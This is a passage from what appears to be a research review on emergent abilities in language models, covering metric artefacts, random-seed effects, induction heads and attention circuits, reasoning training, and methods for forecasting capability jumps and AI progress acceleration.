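The smooth metric is still useful as a warning. Someone who knew the steps of the 20-step task could test them separately, see the success rate on each step climb from 80% to 90%, and expect the whole task to become feasible soon. But Barak adds that we often don't know how to break a task into steps until somebody has solved it. In that case, a forecaster might predict a model's loss very accurately and still not know which new tasks the model will be able to do.

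### What the metric argument rules out

A sudden rise in a score is not enough to show a sudden change in the model, though people used to infer one from the other freely. Since Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics, anyone who claims such a change has to show it with a continuous metric, enough test questions and enough model sizes. By the same argument, a model that scores zero may still have made progress.

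Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism doesn't disprove the claim that some abilities appear late and couldn't have been extrapolated from earlier scores. They say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their criticism concerns the cases reported so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

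Of the three cases from the beginning, the metric argument looks right for three-digit addition, since steady improvement accounts for GPT-3's scores almost exactly. It looks incomplete for MMLU, because in Du and colleagues' models even the probability of the right option stayed flat up to a threshold. We can't tell from the published scores whether it holds for Word in Context, because they show that PaLM beat chance and smaller models didn't, but not whether the smaller models had been leaning towards the right answer.

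In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer went much further and suggested that if artificial general intelligence arrives, we should be able to see it coming. The experiments don't support that. As CSET pointed out, a forecaster would need the smooth metric before the jump. The forecaster would also need to know what level of that metric is enough for success. If a developer's next model raises the success rate on each step of a 20-step cyberattack from 80% to 95%, the rate of completed attacks rises from about 1 in 90 to more than 1 in 3. If the developer had measured only completed attacks, the earlier model would more likely than not have scored zero on a test of 50 attempts.

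## What changes in a model when an ability appears

Some jumps remain when the metric changes, as in Du and colleagues' MMLU experiment. Researchers can investigate these jumps in two main ways, by training the same model many times or by comparing copies saved just before and just after the ability appeared.

### Lucky and unlucky runs

A published scaling curve usually has one training run at each model size, but training also depends on random choices, such as the starting weights, which a random seed determines. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained at least 200 small models at each size, identical except for their seeds. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that failed.

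Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often:

| Model | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Any single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 13.5% | 5% or 90% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 39% | 5% or 90% |
| Large | 0.8 | 73% | 5% or 90% |

The average score rises steadily, but no single run scores close to it. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 72% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and a 14% chance of seeing a larger model do worse than a smaller one, which could look as if scaling had destroyed the ability.

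In one of the real tasks, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on adding 40-digit numbers. The most common result jumped at a certain model size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which is a continuous metric, and the clusters remained.

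There was also a real threshold. One-layer models of every width were perfect on the lengths they were trained on but never succeeded on longer numbers. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who relies on a single scaling curve is therefore likely to overestimate the minimum size. Even if they trained ten of the small models in the table, there would be a 35% chance that all ten failed.

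Training a large model dozens of times costs too much, so for MMLU, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most of the models scored close to 0%. With 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters had no cluster near 0% when practice questions made up 10% of the mixture.

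Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score near 0%. The models in the lower cluster hadn't learned to answer with a letter. The experiment is good evidence that luck can determine whether a model learns an answer format, but it isn't much evidence about whether luck determines what a model knows about law or medicine. It also doesn't explain GPT-3's jump on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the four letters, so a model that hadn't learned the format would still have scored about 25%.

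The two clusters can also reflect two different rules. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark does sleep", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Does the dog that can bark sleep?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The question examples in training fitted both rules. On new sentences, most six-layer models always used the correct rule, but some always used the crude one. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they did not consistently apply either rule.

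### Attention heads and copying

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. For each position in the text, a head gives every available token a score, s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then passes on a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights make up the head's attention pattern. The usual conversion is called softmax:

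weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all tokens k)

If 100 tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 1%. Raising one token's score to 2 increases its weight to only 7%, but a score of 4 increases it to 36% and a score of 6 to 80%. Picking one token out of a longer text takes a higher score, since among 1,000 tokens a score of 6 gives a weight of only 29%.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a story introduces a character called Vorn Tallick and later mentions "Vorn" again. If each name is one token, the pair works like this:

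1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Tallick" now also holds the information that "Vorn" came just before.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, gives most of its weight to the position where the preceding token matches the current one. It then raises the probability of the token it finds there, "Tallick".

The same procedure works for any two tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training.

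Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Early in training, every model with more than one layer suddenly got much better at in-context learning, the ability to use the text in its input to predict what comes next without changing its weights. Induction heads formed at the same time. When the researchers altered the models' design so that these heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement happened at that point too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, so other changes that happened at the same time could explain their improvement.

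*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model that reached 99.99% accuracy after a similar sudden change. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output lowered its accuracy only to 99.98%, so by the end of training those heads contributed almost entirely by supplying information to the second layer.

This sudden change happens during training. Models of very different sizes all go through it early, so the finished models all have induction heads, and a graph of their scores against size needn't show a jump.

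### Transplanting an attention pattern

In June 2026, Baherwani and colleagues linked these sudden changes to both model size and luck. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among models of the same size.

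The researchers then tested whether a change in attention patterns was responsible. They gave the same text to the first saved copy that solved a task and to the copy saved just before it. They ran the earlier copy again with one head's attention pattern replaced by the later copy's, leaving everything else unchanged, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. After trying every head, they replaced the patterns of the most effective ones together, up to 16 at a time.

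The transplant recovered most of the missing performance on repetition, pattern completion, and sentences such as "When Ana and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to", where the model has to answer "Ana". The earlier copy could evidently do most of the remaining computation already, but it hadn't learned which earlier tokens to take information from.

The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same example they then reported, so the test doesn't show how many heads the ability normally needs. It is still strong evidence that attention patterns were the bottleneck. For most of the run, the saved copies were 1,000 training steps apart, so the "sudden" change could have been gradual within that interval, though the interval is less than 1% of the full run.

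Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn sooner because they have more attention heads, each of which is another chance to find the right pattern. They tested this on artificial tasks with a known right pattern, and models with more heads ended up with lower loss. Longer inputs made learning much harder. In one task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right cells, the models learned almost immediately.

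In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar effect mathematically for a simplified transformer. In their model, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

Pretraining loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill suddenly in this way. The model may learn thousands of separate patterns at different times, each affecting only a small share of the text, so the sudden improvements average out across all the text.

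### An onset without warning

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer et al., 2026) explains why learning to copy can be abrupt. The model it studies has one layer and one attention head, and has to output the token before each position. Copying the previous token is the first of the two steps that an induction head relies on.

The head can learn either of two competing attention patterns. It can spread its attention evenly over the whole sequence, which reveals only how often each token occurs, or put it all on the preceding token, which solves the task. The theory assigns every possible pattern a penalty, which is higher if the pattern fits the training data badly, and also if few settings of the model's weights would produce it.

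With little data, the even pattern is the better solution. Its mistakes count for more as the data grows, and at about 300 training sequences in one set-up, the copying pattern becomes better. The best solution then switches from one to the other with no intermediate stage, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. Lavie and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, and the networks made the switch at almost the predicted point.

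The jump depends on softmax. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the head first spread its weight evenly and then shifted gradually towards copying, so someone watching the model could have seen the ability coming. With softmax, neither the loss nor the attention pattern gave any sign of the change beforehand.

The jump is still predictable in one sense, because the theory predicts where it will happen. But Lavie and colleagues could derive that prediction only because the task was so simple. They also compared networks trained on different amounts of data, not networks of different sizes.

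Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, provide evidence on jumps that appear as models get larger. They trained models on web text mixed with made-up biographies. When the biographies were too small a share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, which remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Their explanation is that a model's limited capacity goes first to whatever lowers its loss most. A larger model has capacity left over, so at some size it starts to learn the biographies.

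These experiments make it hard to argue that every jump comes from the metric, but they involve small models and simple tasks. The largest Pythia model in the study has less than a 400th of GPT-3's parameters, and continuing a sequence is far easier than answering questions about law. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and harder abilities. Luck may matter less in larger models, as it did for the repetition task, or it may affect harder abilities that nobody has tested with enough seeds.

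### Format, examples or a new method

A benchmark score can jump because of something much narrower than the ability the benchmark is named after. In the retrained Qwen models, the jump came mostly from the habit of answering with a letter, which is useful but is not general intelligence.

Another possibility is that the model gets better at using its prompt. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did only slightly better than guessing when the prompt contained no worked examples, except on a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that most reported emergent abilities were really in-context learning.

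Berti and colleagues object that later models do far better. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. This is a good reason not to apply Lu and colleagues' conclusion to current models, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the older ones. The later models also had extensive reasoning training, so their scores can't be used to isolate the effect of size.

An experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), also covered in Berti and colleagues' survey, supports the importance of in-context learning. They trained one version of Llama 2 further on Basque alone and another on Basque mixed with 20% English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text. But the mixed version's accuracy on Basque multiple-choice tests jumped by eight points within 2,000 training steps, while the Basque-only version never made a similar jump. The Basque-only version had lost nearly all its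 ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which the researchers measured with wordless puzzles such as picking the largest number in a list. The result is also evidence against using loss alone to predict when an ability will appear, at least when the training text changes.

If Lu and colleagues are right, there are fewer separate emergent abilities than the long lists suggest. But working out a task from a few examples is itself fairly general, more so than most of the 22 tasks, so their result is stronger evidence against many unrelated jumps than against a general improvement.

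A model can also acquire a new internal method. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama3-70B. They used puzzles in which the model sees a few short sequences and has to continue a new one by the same rule. After "la ti la" and "wo fe wo", for example, "ge ny" should continue with "ge". They found three groups of heads:

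1. Heads in early layers replace the tokens with abstract roles, so "la ti la" and "wo fe wo" both become A B A.
2. Heads in middle layers predict the next role, A.
3. Heads in later layers look up which token has that role in the new sequence, which gives "ge".

According to Berti and colleagues, a simple decoder could identify the role from the model's internal activity more than 98% of the time, even for tokens it hadn't seen before. Three families of models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters had similar heads, but four versions of GPT-2, all with 1.5 billion or fewer, lacked robust heads of the first kind and did badly on the puzzles. The mechanism may therefore appear as models get larger, though GPT-2 is also much older and was trained on different data. Puzzles like these are a small part of reasoning, so the evidence does not yet support Yang and colleagues' view that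 such mechanisms are the basis of emergent reasoning.

A new method can also replace one that already worked. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examines networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few rules and a small vocabulary first solved the task with simple statistics, then developed symbolic mechanisms with further training. This resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later starts to get new examples right. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports the same pattern for questions that require combining two facts, where a circuit that generalises gradually replaces one that memorises. Scores on the training examples alone would not show the change.

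A single jump may also involve more than one new circuit. *Beyond Induction Heads* extended the copying task so that models had to infer which task a set of examples demonstrated. The models learned this in several phases, each with its own circuit.

### A stricter test of emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) apply the complexity-science meaning of "emergence" to language models. They argue that an ability is emergent only if the system has reorganised internally so that a shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking every molecule. By this definition, a surprising score is not enough to show emergence, and the change does not have to be abrupt.

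They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation.
- The system reorganises rapidly at a critical point.
- The system compresses information and uses the compressed version.
- It discovers a small set of building blocks that it can combine.
- What it learns on one task helps with different ones.

They ask for evidence from inside the model because training adjusts every parameter individually on text that already contains much human knowledge, so a high score might reflect a huge collection of special cases. A sudden rise in scores isn't enough either. A computer program can go from useless to working perfectly when somebody adds the last missing loop, but nobody would call that emergence. By the same reasoning, a factor analysis of benchmark scores can't establish emergence, because it summarises the scores without examining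 what produces them.

Induction heads come close to passing this test in small models. A one-sentence rule predicts what the heads do with tokens that never appeared together in training, and disabling the heads removes much of the behaviour. The abstract-role heads are a better candidate for something general. For most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei and colleagues' list, nobody has yet done the work needed to decide. Even a promising case can turn out to be more complicated than it looked. A model trained only on Othello moves seemed to have formed a compact internal map of the board, but another study described the map as a large collection of rules of thumb.

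Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They think intelligence means solving many problems efficiently with a few adaptable ideas. A calculator is very capable, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. On their view, language models had shown emergent capability at best.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a sentence of instruction can, within minutes, reorganise how a person approaches a task, and that nobody had demonstrated this in a language model. The invented-language tests of 2026 weaken that argument somewhat, since models followed unfamiliar grammar rules from a written description alone. But following a rule during one conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so Krakauer and colleagues could reasonably ask for evidence of a lasting reorganisation.

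In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that neural networks already show genuine emergence because their abilities come from many simple units working together and can't be derived from the behaviour of each unit. The only way to find out what a network will learn is to train it. Havlík also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth can alter a network as much as choosing all the weights again. That sensitivity fits well with the differences between seeds.

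Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that emergence doesn't have to be sudden, but doubts that a mechanistic explanation could settle whether it has occurred. The circuit studies partly answer this doubt. Researchers have found useful descriptions at a level between single units and whole abilities, and have used them to make an ability appear early. Havlík could reply that researchers found the circuits only after training had produced them.

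The disagreement is partly about whether an ability counts as emergent because it couldn't be derived in advance or because it can be described compactly afterwards. Havlík's definition covers most of what a network learns, including abilities that improve smoothly. It may fairly describe complex systems, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular jump is a sign of general intelligence. The stricter definition is more useful for that, although it can't yet be applied to most abilities.

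### Jumps from reasoning training and tools

Some of the largest recent jumps didn't require a bigger model. Developers now train models to reason at length, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checker rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A jump produced this way isn't emergent as Wei and colleagues use the term, because their definition compares smaller models with larger ones.

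People disagree about whether reasoning training creates abilities or only brings out ones the model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) claims that pretraining sets a ceiling that no later training can exceed. This is false of reinforcement learning in general, since OpenAI Five started with random weights and became a champion-level Dota 2 player through practice. But it could still be roughly true of the amounts and kinds of practice that language models get.

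Repeated attempts help to distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose the original model solves a problem 2% of the time. In 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the benchmark score jumps, although the original model could already solve the problem occasionally. Either way, a user who needs a dependable answer benefits from the improvement.

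The case for a new ability is stronger if the original model never succeeds, but that is hard to establish, because the true success rate could still be about 0.3% after 1,000 failures in a row. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that many studies found no real extension of ability, while one found solutions that the original model hadn't produced.

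*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity linked to things such as formatting or arithmetic. Formatting changed first, and about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 training steps. When training continued for 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, accuracy under a lenient marking rule rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This suggests that early training mainly taught the model how to present its answers, and that longer training modestly improved its reasoning.

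*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) reports that reasoning training mainly strengthened a shift in the model's internal representation of the problem that happens while it writes out its reasoning. After training, this representation improved more by the end of the reasoning, which fits the idea that the model had learned to make better use of what it knew.

Whether training adds something new seems to depend on the problems and on the model's earlier training. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved in two ways. It learned to choose better among strategies it had already seen when its earlier examples showed a variety of them. Harder practice problems also encouraged it to get better at carrying out a strategy. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning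 Language Models* (2025) found true gains from reinforcement learning only under certain conditions, including that pretraining had left the model room to improve on the task. These results count against the strict ceiling. They also help explain why studies disagree, since a researcher who tests problems that pretraining covered heavily will probably find only better use of old abilities.

Tools can raise a score without changing the model. A model that rarely multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly can do so nearly every time with a calculator. Better memory features similarly raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. In such cases, the jump belongs to the whole system, so a fair comparison between models has to give them the same tools. But a tool can also increase the differences between models. A model that often writes nearly correct code gains a lot from being able to run it and fix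 the errors, while a model that can't understand the error messages gains almost nothing.

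## How far jumps can be predicted

A jump can be both sharp and predictable, because sharpness describes the shape of the curve once all the points are in, while predictability depends on what someone could have worked out from the earlier points. Water boils abruptly, for example, but anyone with a thermometer can see it coming. A slow rise can also surprise people if nobody was measuring it.

For people who have to prepare for dangerous abilities, whether a jump can be predicted matters more than whether it is sudden. If a developer knows a year ahead that its models will be able to write working malware, it can prepare safeguards in time, even if the ability arrives all at once. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that policymakers need time to plan for abilities such as deception or help with biological weapons. Developers can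 already forecast the pretraining loss fairly well, but that isn't enough for this kind of planning.

### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in scoring at which performance becomes hard to predict. They used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result tracked training compute across the models in a family at each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score.

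On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Averaging over a huge amount of text therefore isn't the only reason loss is predictable, since this measure tracks compute closely even on single questions. When the right answer's probability was divided by the total for all the answer options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the results into right-or-wrong marks lowered the correlations further.

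The trouble comes from the wrong options, whose probabilities can rise along with the right one's, so a forecaster has to predict several quantities instead of one. Suppose that the right option's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while a rival's rises from 0.08 to 0.25. Ignoring the other options, the results are:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
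| Probability of the rival | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Loss on the right option | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Right option's share of the two | 56% | 44% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right option more probability than the smaller one did, but now gets the question wrong. Its Brier score also gets worse, even though that metric is continuous. In the real data, switching from the right option's share of the probability to the Brier score made little difference to predictability. A metric can therefore make a jump look smooth in hindsight without making it any easier to forecast.

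A high correlation shows only that a score tends to rise with compute, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how large a forecaster's errors would be. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might find scaling laws for the wrong options as well, which would make whole benchmarks more predictable.

### How often scores follow the loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from another team's experiments to see whether each score formed a roughly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. Only the last of these patterns is a jump, so the remaining 61% doesn't measure how often abilities emerge unpredictably.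 A different curve might also fit some of the 28, although an S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate before its steep part begins.

Small changes to an experiment can alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one team's results and followed a clean line in another's. The teams' set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer options. One team found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Forecasters should therefore check a trend from someone else's experiment before using it.

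A more encouraging finding is that models that reach the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or the way they split text into tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, credit this result to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). It fits the shared curves that Du and colleagues found for three sizes of model.

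This is compatible with the 39% figure because the two findings concern different questions. If two models trained on the same text both have a loss of 2.0, they should be about equally good at arithmetic, but nobody knows how good until someone has trained and tested one of them. The finding is also less useful for forecasting because it requires the models to share training data, and developers change their data between generations. Reasoning training, which comes after pretraining, can also raise scores without changing the original pretraining loss.

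Even forecasting the loss requires tuning small models carefully. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tunes small models badly could therefore mistake a larger model's easier tuning for a jump.

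### Bringing the threshold forward

Performance on a task is hardest to predict when every existing model scores at chance. Snell and colleagues address this by finetuning the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models begin to score above chance at a higher loss, so weaker models can show the ability. Finetuning on more examples raises that loss threshold further.

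The method describes a score with a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score on the flat part and A is the slope after the bend. E is the loss at which the bend occurs, and it depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues finetune weak models on different amounts of data, estimate k, α and C from the results, and then set D to the handful of solved examples that a model would normally see in its prompt. With made-up values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75, the threshold is a loss of 2.20 for 8,000 examples, 2.10 for 1,000 and 1.83 for five. The last figure would be the forecast for ordinary models.

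In tests on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks, the method placed the threshold within 0.1 of the true loss each time. Many of the errors were much smaller, but an error of 0.1 can represent a large difference in compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes about three times as much compute for models with a few billion parameters, and more than ten times as much for models approaching 100 billion.

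In the best cases, the forecast worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months, which would give 18 months' warning. But better algorithms shorten that time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. With both trends combined, the warning is about six months. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, so the warning could be anywhere from just over three months to 18.

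Larger models had already scored above chance on all four benchmarks. The tests therefore show that the method can find a threshold that exists, but not how often it would predict one that never appears. Using the method on a dangerous ability would also require collecting examples of that ability and training models on them, which is itself risky.

### Counting rare successes

Tasks such as writing code have no answer options to guess from, so even one success is evidence of some ability. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models attempt each problem repeatedly until they solved it once or twice, or reached a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2 in 40,000, or 0.005%, which an ordinary test would almost certainly record as zero.

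They then assumed that the success rate grows with the number of parameters, N, according to

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with a billion succeeds once in 100. The formula then predicts 16% for 10 billion parameters and 48% for 100 billion. Testing each model once on each of 100 problems would give scores of about 0%, 1%, 16% and 48%, which looks like a jump, but the first two success rates would have been enough to forecast it.

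Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast how a model with 2.4 billion would perform. In their best-known result, they predicted that the larger model would score 5.987% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and it scored 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four forecasts; the others were off by 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value. The larger model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used for the forecast, and it failed at least 94% of the time on every task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models make measurable progress before an ordinary test can detect it, but weak evidence that the performance of a model ten or a hundred times larger can be forecast.

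The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses make rare real successes hard to detect. It also fails on some tasks without answer choices. On five of eight tasks that required models to learn unusual patterns from their prompts, success rates rose faster than the formula predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence.

Multi-step reasoning doesn't explain the acceleration. The paper proves that if the success rate on each step follows the formula, the success rate on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly determines the result. Its preferred explanation is that a model contains more than one circuit for the task, and that a circuit which improves faster with size eventually overtakes the one behind the early successes. A forecaster who had measured only the first circuit would underestimate larger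 models' performance. The evidence is thin, since each task had only 20 questions and a curve with two circuits has more freedom to fit the data, but it is still a reason not to assume that a smooth early trend will continue.

Another approach is to find easier tasks on which small models' results correlate with later success on the hard task. Berti and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2024) took this approach and found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. All these methods must also account for differences between random seeds, because one unlucky small run can distort a trend.

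### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so outsiders often have to forecast from release dates. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena from release dates, then predicted benchmark scores from those ratings. On older data, this two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates.

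For January 2026, they forecast that agents with carefully designed software around the model would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. The best published score in early 2026 was 80.9%, about six points lower. They had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method left out the effect of longer reasoning. It may have been too high because their curve rose towards 100%, while faulty tasks probably limit the score achievable without memorised fixes to about 84%. Memorised fixes may also have raised the published score.

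Their other forecast, 54%, was for a plain agent limited to 50 messages per task, so the record score doesn't test it. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much the score depends on the effort people put into the agent. They expected the plain agent to reach 90% almost two years later than the best agents.

A miss of six points over about a year is a good result, but this was an easy kind of forecast. The best public agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 62.2% when the forecast was made, so forecasters didn't have to predict when scores would rise above zero. The forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, were much less precise. The central estimate for when agents would match the expert baseline was around December 2026, but the 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use to a regulator.

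### Looking for a change of pace

Researchers can also watch a composite score for signs that overall progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fit two connected straight lines to the capabilities of leading models over time, estimating the date where the lines meet as part of the fit. They count the change as an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting acceleration on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method never missed one, only about 23% of alarms would be correct. The researchers therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Even a correct alarm comes after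 the change has begun, so it cannot predict the change.

On real data, the method put a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold. Separately, Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The six-month gap between the two dates gives some idea of how precisely these methods can date a break.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well each predicted later results. For three of four measures (ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index), the best description was one line for models that reason at length and another for those that don't. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no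 outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training. The results therefore make a real acceleration in those fields likely, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

The evidence for a second break in 2025 or 2026 is much weaker. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved in nearly a straight line since September 2024, gaining about 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. Extending that line to September 2026 gives about 166, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored. The 90% range for a new model that month was roughly 162 to 171. If progress had doubled in speed in June, a typical leading model would have scored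 about 170 by September. That is still inside the range, so nobody could have detected the change from one release.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that an unusually strong agentic result from earlier in 2026 is only one data point, and that it could be due to an unusually large increase in training compute, which might not be repeatable.

Developers can look for a break in the trend sooner than outsiders because they have access to unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November, draws partly on Anthropic's version of ECI. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's figure for the trend is higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. METR considers the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Anthropic redacted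 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgment.

A composite score can also rise steadily while one ability jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECI of 161 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, close to the existing trend. Over the same two months, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up rose about eightfold, which the ECI alone gave no reason to expect.
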